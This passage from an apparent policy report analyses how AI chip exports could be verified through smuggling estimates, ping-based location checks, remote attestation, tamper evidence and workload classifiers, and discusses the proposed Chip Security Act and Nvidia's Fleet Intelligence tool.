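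Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how much computing power had been smuggled to China. The first added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this total for doubtful allegations and failed deliveries, then increased it for undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second method multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each one handled, which gave about 700,000. The first method assumes that authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of smuggling, with a range from 10% to 80%. Epoch AI based this rate partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling.

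Two earlier estimates from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk are lower, but their ranges overlap with Epoch AI's.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

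The agreement between the CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates is weaker confirmation than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used much of the CNAS method for its grey-market calculation.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check, and a verifier can use them without help from the country the chips passed through. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Individual shipments are harder to trace. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that works from trade and corporate records, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, well under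 1% of the gap.

Press reports say Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Under Epoch AI's model, it is possible that none of the missing 50,000 reached China. Customs data could show how many processors Megaspeed had bought, but someone had to visit its data centres and count the servers to discover that any were missing.

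## Checking from abroad where the chips are

Counting servers in person, as at Megaspeed, takes staff, travel and permission to enter. In ping-based location verification, a computer abroad estimates a chip's location by timing its replies. This works only if the operator keeps the chip switched on and connected to the internet, but it requires nothing from the host state.

### How the timing check works

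The verifier sets up landmark servers, which are ordinary computers whose locations it knows for certain. It also needs a list of the chips and the locations their owners have declared. A check then takes five steps.

1. A landmark server sends the chip a challenge, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
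3. The landmark server checks the signature, which confirms that this chip replied and not some other machine.
4. The landmark server reads from its own clock how long the exchange took.
5. The verifier converts that time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The conversion is simple:

greatest distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in glass fibre. If a landmark gets a chip's reply 3 milliseconds after sending a request, the signal has travelled at most 600 km there and back, so the chip is within 300 km of the landmark. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to that limit. With several landmarks, the verifier draws a circle around each, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

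A slow reply is weak evidence of anything, because congestion, slow equipment, roundabout cables or a smuggler holding the reply back can all add delay, and any delay enlarges the circle in which the chip could be. But nothing the smuggler does to the network can bring a reply back sooner than the signal could travel, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is close. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the method has been shown working on H100 chips.

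One of two ways around the limit is to use a faster signal. Radio waves in air and light in some new hollow fibres travel at about 300 km per millisecond, which increases the radius of the 3-millisecond circle from 300 km to 450 km. A smuggler would need such a link along most of the route, which is expensive, but a verifier who wants certainty should assume the higher speed.

The other way to fool the location check is to steal the chip's key. Someone who extracts it can have a different machine next to the landmark sign the replies while the real chip works in another country. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary holding the chip may be able to extract the key. They propose identifying each chip by small physical peculiarities instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale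 tests.

Some systems also estimate the chip's position from the usual relation between delay and distance. This is more precise when no one deliberately delays the replies, but a cheater can shift the estimate by adding different delays to different replies. The greatest-distance calculation doesn't have this weakness.

### Slow networks and distant landmarks

Whether a circle is small enough depends on what lies inside it. American officials mainly want to know that a chip is not in China. The table gives the slowest reply to landmarks in four Asian capitals that would rule out China, using approximate straight-line distances.

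| Landmark | Distance to nearest part of China | Slowest reply that rules out China, ordinary fibre | Same, at the speed of light in air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 1,900 km | 19 ms | 12 ms |
| Bangkok | 830 km | 8.3 ms | 5.5 ms |
| Vientiane | 360 km | 3.6 ms | 2.4 ms |
| Hanoi | 135 km | 1.3 ms | 0.9 ms |

A data centre near Kuala Lumpur could pass the location check even with a mediocre connection to a local landmark. In Hanoi the margin is only about a millisecond, and the chip's signing time uses up part of it unless the verifier knows the minimum signing time.

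Suppose the chip is in Vientiane, the capital of Laos, and the nearest landmark is in Bangkok, about 520 km away. Over a straight fibre the reply would take 5.2 milliseconds, which is fast enough to rule out China at fibre speed. If the cable is twice as long as the straight line, the reply takes 10.4 milliseconds and an honest chip fails every time. One landmark in Vientiane would fix this, but the verifier would need a site there that it trusts. If the landmark isn't where the verifier thinks it is, or someone tampers with its clock, every distance measured from it is wrong.

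Routing can be much worse than that, because traffic between neighbouring countries sometimes goes through an exchange on another continent. If a message from Lagos to Accra, about 400 km apart, travels through London, the round trip takes at least 100 milliseconds. That delay gives a circle with a radius of 10,000 km, which covers half the Earth's surface.

A verifier can remove some of the error by sending many challenges and keeping the fastest reply, because congestion varies. This does not remove the error from a detour, which adds the same delay every time. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which draws on interviews with seven professors, links accuracy to the density of landmarks and the quality of regional networks, and reports a median error below 100 km in research. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* estimates that good worldwide accuracy would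 take fewer than 500 landmarks. Host states with few data centres are likely to be the last to get landmarks, and their networks are often the slowest.

Even a low error rate creates a lot of work. If a country has 10,000 tracked chips, and a chip in its declared location fails its daily check one time in a thousand, the verifier gets about ten false alarms a day. The country's government may have nobody to send to investigate them.

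### CSET's assessment

The most thorough public evaluation of the idea is *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It compares ways of locating exported chips on four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Roughly, an outsider must be able to confirm the result, the result must place the chip closely enough and be hard to fake, and the verifier must be able to repeat the check after the chip has had time to move.

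In an interview with Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Feldgoise listed five kinds of method for checking where chips are: physical inspections, inspections by mail, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, inference from the networks a chip connects to, and ping-based checks. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The others all fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

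Satellite positioning is far more precise than timing but easier to falsify, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argued in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). Video has a newer problem, which is that an operator could use AI to produce a synthetic feed, as Avellar notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026).

On cost, CSET concludes that a ping-based system would be feasible but not trivial. The team simulated more than 10 million scenarios with varying assumptions and compared how many diverted chips each method would find per dollar. Inspections did not beat ping-based checks in any of them. The gap should widen as exports grow, because adding a chip to a timing system costs much less than adding a site to an inspector's route. In 2024 IAPS estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and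 run for several years. That is a useful lower figure, but software-only signing is the easiest version to cheat.

R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), which opposes the idea, describes how CSET compared three ways of signing. Signing in ordinary software is the cheapest and least secure. Dedicated hardware is the most secure but can't be added to chips already sold. CSET chose the middle option, signing in firmware, the low-level code that runs on the chip and that its maker can update. Firmware signing depends on a protected area that some export-controlled chips lack. The system would also need between 39 and 500 landmark servers.

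Location verification has serious shortcomings, which CSET says have had too little attention. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays an accuracy of about 20 miles (32 km) at best, too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. A signal in fibre makes a 64 km round trip in about a third of a millisecond, so a very small delay is enough to spoil the result. The coarse accuracy matters more to a treaty verifier than to American export officials, because moving chips from a declared building to a hidden one across town would not trigger an alert.

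A timing check also works only when the chip is on and connected. Avellar notes that it gives little visibility while chips are being shipped or stored. The servers that Malaysian customs found at Kuala Lumpur airport were in this situation. A chip that does not respond may be in a crate, broken, behind a firewall or in China.

R Street Institute also objects on security grounds, arguing that giving a chip's protected area a path to the network would weaken the feature meant to keep customers' data safe, and that attackers could flood the landmark servers with traffic. The second worry is sound, because the verifier would have no evidence without the landmark servers. The first depends on the design, since a program on the chip's host server can carry the challenge to the chip and the signature back, so the chip never has to open its own connection. The firmware would still be new code in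 a sensitive place, and a mistake in it would affect a great many machines at once.

CSET therefore recommends that regulators start with a flexible phase, in which each company uses any method that meets the four criteria, rather than with a mandatory system. After testing, BIS could require one method or leave the choice open.

For a verifier without a local partner, CSET's most useful recommendation is to make a single body responsible for knowing where every chip should be and checking that it is there, however often the chip changes hands. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before anyone plugs it in, and each may assume that someone else is keeping track. The responsible body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. A third party certified by BIS should own the landmark and reporting servers to avoid conflicts of interest, since a chip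 maker that ran the checks itself would be looking for evidence against its own customers.

Inspectors would then visit only the places where the timing looked wrong, which makes sense given how few inspectors there are. Avellar reports that the Trump administration has asked for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, and judges that even this would not close the agency's resource gap. But inspectors still need permission to enter, so a foreign agency could use the timing check to decide where to look and still be refused entry.

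### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, introduced in December 2025 as an optional tool for customers managing large numbers of chips, already does part of this. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that a small program on the customer's servers collects data on the chips' health, integrity and inventory, and that the system combines this data with communication delays to estimate where the equipment is. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reported that the system measures delays in messages to Nvidia's own servers. The software is free and open source.

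On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it will require the tool for "non-US Neocloud providers", meaning newer companies outside the United States that mainly rent out AI chips. The announcement gives no start date, though some reports treated the requirement as already in force. As Voltgrid News points out, it also doesn't specify which chip models are covered or what happens to a provider that refuses. Earlier that month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers in the region would have to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

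Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. If all of them were B200s, they would supply about 230,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 1% of the 20 million or so that Epoch AI has counted worldwide. Coverage of older hardware is doubtful because, according to Voltgrid News, Nvidia has said that the signed reports are available only on its two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, which would exclude the H100 and H200.

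Nvidia has an advantage over a foreign government because it can refuse to sell. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, spoke to Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin called the American rules another hurdle for honest customers, but said he would gladly install the tool if that helped them get approval. Approval matters there because BIS now requires licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

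That pressure works on companies that want to keep buying, but a smuggler who has bought chips through a shell company can leave the program off. The missing reports would be a warning only if someone had listed those chips and expected reports from them, which is why CSET wants one responsible body.

The operator sees the data first and can use the tool to map its chips around the world. Nvidia has the timing information from its servers. BIS sees identity and location when it audits a customer, and Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not said whether the agency gets anything more. The announcement gives the host state no access. A government could ask for access, for example by requiring a copy of the operator's reports as a condition of a data-centre licence. Reading a list of chips and their locations takes much less expertise than inspecting a server hall, but the government would be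 relying on an American company for the facts, which raises objections about sovereignty.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may write such checks into law. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips exported from the United States or moved within or between foreign countries. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) analyses the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Rehman disclaims legal expertise but quotes the text at length. The committee's version offers about four kinds of mechanism, and the Commerce Department decides which to require. Either periodic audits at the buyer's approved site or ping-based checks would be enough. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also lists attestations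 by companies, which would leave the verifier relying on the owner's own statements.

The committee's version gives the government more time than the original did.

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Rule on reporting suspected diversion or tampering | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
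| Government assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
| Stronger mechanisms, if judged appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

If the bill became law in December 2026, the basic requirement could come as late as December 2027 and the stronger one as late as December 2030, though the Commerce Department could move sooner.

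Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits can be announced in advance. An operator who knows the date can borrow chips to fill the racks, or remove chips it doesn't want inspectors to find. Ping-based checks are harder to prepare for because a landmark server can send a challenge at any time.

The wording also limits the bill's use to a compute verifier. The mechanism has to show whether a chip has gone to a "destination of concern", so it might not have to report a chip that moved from its declared site to another building in Malaysia. The duty applies when a chip crosses a border or changes hands abroad, which appears to exclude chips already installed that stay where they are. A clause that lets the Commerce Department record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip would be more useful for a treaty, but it is optional.

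The bill would leave most location data with companies. According to CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports it, companies would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering, and the government would have no live feed. The text quoted by Rehman is broader, requiring companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. In countries with slow networks, that could lead to frequent reports about chips that never moved.

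The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, though they put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

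Foster's account is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the bill, but Nvidia's decision about two weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence makes it more believable. Nvidia can evidently locate newer chips whose owners cooperate. It is less clear whether it can locate chips whose owners are trying to hide them, and the industry's word "untested" is fair for that case.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In July 2026, Chow reported a move to add three export control measures aimed at China to the defence bill, and Beijing's protest (*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). On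 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The Chip Security Act was still a proposal then, and the final text could differ from the Armed Services Committee's version.

### Who uses the chip, and for what

Avellar separates three things an export official may need to verify: where a chip ended up, who has it or can access it, and what they do with it. Measuring the round-trip time of a signal to the chip helps with the first. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which would have the same round-trip time whether it was serving an American firm's cloud business or helping to train a model for a middleman linked to China.

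Location checks don't detect remote rental, which lets a restricted company use a chip for months without moving it. A cluster of 32,000 H100s near Kuala Lumpur could pass every location check for 90 days and complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in that time. To detect the run, the verifier would need evidence from the chips' records or from the company renting them out.

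## What remote attestation can prove about a distant chip

A chip that passes a timing check has signed its reply with a secret key. Remote attestation uses the same kind of signature on a statement of which chip replied and what low-level software it was running. A verifier can check this statement from another continent, which is a large advantage where the host state has no inspectors. But the signature is believable only if the key stays secret, and the key is in a building the operator controls.

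### Keys, certificates and measurements

A digital signature uses a pair of very large numbers, a private key and a public key. The owner signs with the private key and keeps it secret. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but no computer should be able to work out the private key from the public one in a practical amount of time.

*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), an Nvidia white paper, describes how an H100 gets its identity. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique private key into the chip's fuses, which nobody can rewrite. Nvidia keeps the public key and destroys its copies of the private one. It also issues a certificate, a signed document confirming that the public key belongs to a chip Nvidia made.

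The H100 signs its reports with a second key, called the attestation key. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out the process by intercepting traffic between an H100 and the software on its server. The chip makes the attestation key by mixing its fused secret with fingerprints of its firmware, then certifies it with the identity key. If the chip started with different firmware, it should produce a different attestation key.

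A measurement is a fingerprint of a piece of software or a set of configuration settings, which the chip computes using a function that produces a short string of digits. Changing one character of the software changes the whole string, so a verifier can recognise an exact version without reading the code. The verifier also needs to know which measurements to expect, and Nvidia publishes files of these for its drivers and firmware.

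### Trusted execution environments

Attestation is usually the check made before using a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware seals off from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and its administrators. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware encrypts the environment's memory with keys the host system never holds. These environments are meant for commercial uses, such as letting a hospital process patient records on rented servers without trusting the cloud company's staff.

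An AI chip cannot perform remote attestation alone. An H100 needs an Intel, AMD or Arm server processor with its own sealed environment. The processor runs the customer's program in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, and signs a statement about the software that machine started with. The H100 signs a separate report about itself. Data travels between the processor and the H100 in encrypted form.

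When *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) compared confidential computing options for AI chips, only Nvidia's was coming into use on a large scale, and only Microsoft's and Google's clouds offered H100s in this mode for production work. The H100 doesn't encrypt data in its own memory or traffic on the fast links between chips, so a secure job has to send that traffic through the host processor instead. Large training runs exchange data between chips constantly, which gives an operator training on H100s a good reason to leave the mode off. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both the memory and the links.

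Some of the equipment that connects the chips can attest too. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists several of its network cards and a switch. A verifier could use reports from these devices to check part of an operator's account of how a cluster is wired, which matters when a rule counts linked machines as one. This doesn't help with other makers' hardware, so at Horinger, the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, a verifier would depend on whatever Huawei provided.

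### Checking one server

Suppose an operator near Kuala Lumpur has declared a server with Intel processors and eight H100s, and has supplied each chip's identity. The verifier is in another country. The exchange below covers one H100, and the verifier repeats it for the other seven.

1. The verifier picks a random number of at least 128 bits and sends it to a small program on the server. There are more than 10^38 such numbers, so the operator cannot have prepared a reply in advance.
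2. The program passes the number to the H100.
3. The H100 puts the number into a report with 64 measurement records and signs it with its attestation key.
4. The Intel processor signs its own statement about the virtual machine.
5. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate, using its own copy of the root in case someone has tampered with the server's copy. It also asks Nvidia whether any of the certificates has been revoked.
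6. The verifier checks the signature on the report and confirms that the random number is the one it sent.
7. It compares the measurements with Nvidia's files for that version of the driver and firmware.
8. It compares the chip's identity with the operator's declaration.

The verifier has to choose the random number itself. Nvidia's software kit can generate one, but an operator who controlled that step could submit an old report with its original number.

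If seven chips pass and the eighth fails at step 7, the operator may have altered something or misconfigured the server, or the verifier may have the wrong reference file. The verifier cannot tell which from the exchange alone, so somebody has to ask the operator or look at the machine.

The check also depends on outside services. Intel offers a service that examines both kinds of evidence, but it relies on Nvidia's service to verify the H100's report. If Nvidia's service is slow or unavailable, the whole check returns an error, and the random number can expire before the answer arrives. A verifier with a poor connection could run the check on its own computers, but Nertney warns that the verifier's information about revoked certificates may then be out of date.

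Attestation results take little expertise to read. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists them mostly as plain values such as true, false, good or revoked. A host government with one competent clerk and a list of declared chips could understand them, but it would have to rely on Nvidia's definition of "good".

### What the verifier learns

| Question | Can attestation answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did Nvidia make this chip? | Yes, if the certificates lead to Nvidia's root |
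| Which chip is it? | Yes, because each has its own identity |
| What firmware and driver is it running? | Yes, by comparison with the maker's files |
| Where is it? | No, though timing the reply limits the distance |
| How much computing has it done? | No |
| What was the work for? | No |
| How many other chips are there? | No |

Attestation is good for counting chips because each chip has a unique identity. An operator cannot inflate a declaration by presenting the same chip twice, because both reports would carry the same identity. If all eight chips in the Kuala Lumpur server reply, the verifier knows that at least eight genuine chips were switched on.

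Remote attestation gives no information about chips that never reply. A country could have 10,000 registered H100s that attest every day without a fault, while another 3,200 in an unregistered building with no internet connection complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats the search for undeclared chips as a separate task.

The purpose of the work is just as hard to establish. The processor's statement covers the software loaded when the virtual machine starts, and the same driver and system software can train a model or answer customers' questions. The verifier could require system software that records what the chips do afterwards, and attestation would show that the operator had loaded it. But the operator might disguise a prohibited program as a permitted one, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such disguises as an unsolved research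 problem.

The commercial design of trusted execution environments also conflicts with a verifier's needs, because it is meant to hide a customer's work from outsiders. In the H100's full confidential mode, Nvidia switches off the chip's performance counters because an outsider could use them to infer what the customer is doing. Those counters would give a verifier useful evidence of how much work the chip had done.

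### The operator has the machine

Nertney's white paper includes basic physical attacks among the threats the H100 should withstand, but excludes sophisticated ones. A basic attack might involve placing a device on a connection to read the data passing through. Gu and colleagues describe the same limit, and add that opening a modern chip package to probe its insides is difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

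That boundary makes sense for cloud customers. A cloud company's staff could in principle attack its own servers, but the company would lose its business if anyone found out. An operator trying to evade a treaty, by contrast, has the machines for years, chooses who enters the building, and may have its own government's help. If it owns 10,000 chips, it can ruin a hundred while its engineers learn and still have 9,900. In a country with no inspectors, nobody from outside is there to notice the tampering.

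Researchers with physical access have already defeated current trusted execution environments. Gu and colleagues also cite a series of security flaws in the Intel and AMD environments that Nvidia's chips rely on, and point out that anyone who breaks into the virtual machine undermines the protection of the AI chip attached to it. Makers can fix many such flaws with updates, and attestation lets the verifier reject a server that runs an outdated version, but it can't help with a flaw that the maker doesn't know about.

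The threat from a successful attack depends on how many chips it compromises. Each H100 has its own key, so an operator who extracts one key can impersonate only one chip. To make 3,200 diverted H100s appear to be in their declared building, the operator would have to extract 3,200 keys and risk destroying a chip each time. A flaw in the shared design would be far worse, since an attacker might be able to exploit it on every chip of the same model. Baker and colleagues expect determined states to be able to get around verification features in chips until research makes substantial progress.

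### Evidence of tampering

Ansari argues that hardware for checking compute should be tamper-evident rather than absolutely tamper-proof. A tamper-proof device would have to keep out everyone, including a state with a good laboratory, while a tamper-evident one only has to show that someone got in, as a seal on a container does. Ansari's model is the IAEA, whose checks are worthwhile without unbreakable seals.

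Making tampering detectable, rather than impossible, seems the right aim for now. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists resistance to well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, among the problems still open, and a device that nobody can break could take many years to develop. A commercial operator that expects an inspector to find a broken seal also has a lot to lose from tampering, starting with its supply of new chips.

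A broken seal is evidence of tampering only once someone sees it. A photograph from the operator is a poor substitute for an inspection, since the operator can stage or fake one. A chip that erased its key when opened would stop replying, which from a distance looks the same as a power cut. Someone also has to record the seals while the machines are known to be sound, so servers already in use need a visit before the checks begin as well as later ones.

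Inspectors need not examine every machine. At a site with 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers of eight, a hidden 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP would need 3,200 H100s, which fill 400 servers. If the operator has tampered with all 400, an inspector who examines 12 servers at random has about a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. A run of 10^24 FLOP would need only 40 servers, and the inspector would have to examine about 135 for the same chance. These figures assume that tampering always leaves a mark and that the inspector recognises it, which takes training.

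Even with remote attestation, a state without inspectors has to admit someone from outside, whether a foreign official or a hired auditor.

### Who holds the root keys

Each certificate in the chain gets its authority from the one above it, up to a root certificate that the maker signs itself. Anyone who controls the root private key could certify a chip that does not exist, or certify an attacker's key as that of a genuine H100. According to Nvidia's documentation for its network switches, the company manages the root key centrally and keeps the next level at its headquarters, while further authorities at each manufacturing facility certify individual devices. A thief or dishonest employee at one of those facilities might be able to create false identities without access to the root key.

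Besides holding the root key, Nvidia designs the chip, signs the firmware, publishes the correct measurements and runs the service that reports revoked certificates. An American export official may accept this arrangement, since American law binds the company. A Chinese official has much less reason to, because Washington might press Nvidia to approve altered firmware or a false identity. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for any verification built into chips.

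Outsiders can check little of this themselves. Gu and colleagues found that most of the components behind Nvidia's confidential mode are closed, and that the published descriptions leave many details undefined. In one test, they tried to read the H100's control registers, which hold its settings, from outside the sealed environment. Confidential mode hid all but 1,042 fields, about 0.02% of the total. Some access is necessary to manage the hardware, and the researchers did not show that these fields were dangerous. They asked Nvidia to explain what the fields do.

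One answer is to publish the design, so that engineers from rival countries could examine the same files for hidden weaknesses. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source designs for a root of trust, the small part of a chip that starts first and is the basis for verifying everything loaded after it. Baker and colleagues want open, heavily reviewed designs for secure start-up, confidential computing and tamper protection, which leading chip makers would then adopt.

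Even if a chip's design were published, a factory could make something different, and Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its design files as an open research challenge. A treaty would also have to specify who holds the root key, and a small host state would probably have little say in the choice.

### The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased AI models. They described no immediate threat to the public and said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards, newer American standards that rest on different mathematics. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so the effect on the keys in AI chips is unknown.

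The H100's identity key uses 384-bit elliptic-curve cryptography, a common basis for digital signatures. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, took the agency's wording to mean that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought, and that the 384-bit curve P-384 "might" do as a stopgap. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384, so its appearance in the new advisory is little evidence of which curves are weak.

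Google's behaviour fits Valsorda's reading. Martin (2026), in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*, reports that from March 2027 the Chrome browser will show a warning on websites that rely on certificate authorities using P-256, a 256-bit curve. Google did not explain why it singled out that curve. This evidence is circumstantial, and too weak to conclude that the H100's larger key is safe. The server's processor also has signing keys, so a weakness in those keys would undermine the check as well.

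If the weakness reached a chip's identity key, an attacker might be able to calculate the private key from the public one. The cost of extracting keys chip by chip would then no longer protect the system, because the attacker would not need to open any chips. A fix would also be slow. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum methods by the middle of 2027, but Nvidia cannot rewrite a key burned into a chip's fuses. It would need another way to identify chips already sold, or verifiers would have to stop accepting their signatures.

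Makers of new chips can avoid this problem if they plan for it. Stern (2026), in conference slides on quantum-resistant cryptography, advised that all new hardware should at least be upgradable to the new methods, which probably requires a quantum-resistant signature in the root of trust. Until such chips replace current ones, a verifier should avoid relying on signatures alone. Ping-based location checks would not be an independent backup, because they rely on the same kind of signature, but an inspector's count of the chips in the racks would still be valid.

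## Counting and limiting computation with hardware

Attestation can show which chip replied and what firmware it was running, but not how much arithmetic the chip has done or for what purpose. To find out, a verifier has to read the chip's records, put measuring equipment beside it, or repeat some of the work elsewhere. If the host state has no inspectors, someone else has to install the equipment and check later that nobody has tampered with it.

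### How ready the technology is

In April 2026, Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms for governing compute through hardware into seven that monitor what chips do, six that verify claims about them and seven that enforce limits. Ansari rated their readiness on four levels. A "currently deployable" mechanism has a working prototype or a production system, and a "near-term" one needs engineering but no basic research. Mechanisms at the third level need research and development because nobody has built a working prototype. "Speculative" mechanisms are ideas with no clear way to build them.

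Four of the six mechanisms in Ansari's core set for a treaty still require research and development. These are counting operations on the chip, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, sealed monitoring processors, and hardware off-switches. Controls on the chip supply chain are partly in use. Physical inspection could be deployed now, but some host states cannot provide it. These ratings are Ansari's own reading of published work, and chip makers or intelligence agencies may be further along in private.

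New chip features would also spread slowly. Ansari cites an estimate by CNAS researchers that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop them, and that another 4 years would pass before enough chips had them. If the firms started in December 2026, the features would become widespread between mid-2032 and late 2034. Governments could require these features only while a few firms make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari thinks that leverage could erode by about 2032 or last until about 2036.

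### Counters and training classifiers

An H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, memory use, traffic between chips and power draw. As Avellar explains, a cloud provider can put these readings into the usual conversion formula to estimate each customer's total compute. The provider has nothing to install, and the method works if the provider is honest. But an operator hiding its own run can report false readings. Chip makers designed the counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for measuring an adversary's compute.

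Counters also help show whether a chip is training a model or answering customers. A workload classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to tell such jobs apart. Ansari reports that classifiers trained on data such as the MIT Supercloud Dataset recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) describes the data as logs of each job's processor and memory use on an MIT cluster. The challenge was meant to help computing centres match jobs to suitable machines, so users had no reason to disguise their jobs from a regulator. The 95% figure therefore applies to cooperative settings, and Ansari knew of no systematic test against deliberate evasion.

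Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) published such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They took nine built-in readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, and their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. They then spent five rounds trying to evade it, inventing 20 families of disguise and retraining the classifier after each round. The disguises included mixing training with inference, slowing the chip down and imitating cryptocurrency mining. In the last round, the evader had a copy of the classifier and trained only when the copy didn't flag the activity, which hid up to 94% of the training. After retraining on similar disguises, the classifier caught 43% to 87% of the ones it hadn't seen.

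The classifier did better when training ran on several chips at once, catching at least 99.6% of these runs even when they were disguised. But the largest machines in the test had eight chips, and a run that reaches a legal threshold uses thousands. The classifier also wrongly labelled about 3% of its non-training samples as training. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips doing only inference would have about 300 chips wrongly flagged at any moment. A regulator can reduce these false alarms by setting a stricter cut-off, but will then miss more real training.

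All of these results assume that the operator reports counter readings honestly. According to Rahman and Tajdari, a verifier can trust an operator's counters only if the operator cannot tamper with how they are read, the data sent to the verifier is signed, and there is proof that the monitoring program is the approved one. Otherwise an operator can replay readings from an innocent job. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores timing and memory tests that respond to how busy a chip is, for cases where neither the chip nor its server is trustworthy. The tests still run on the operator's machine, so for now counters do little to reduce the verifier's visits to an operator that might cheat.

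### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

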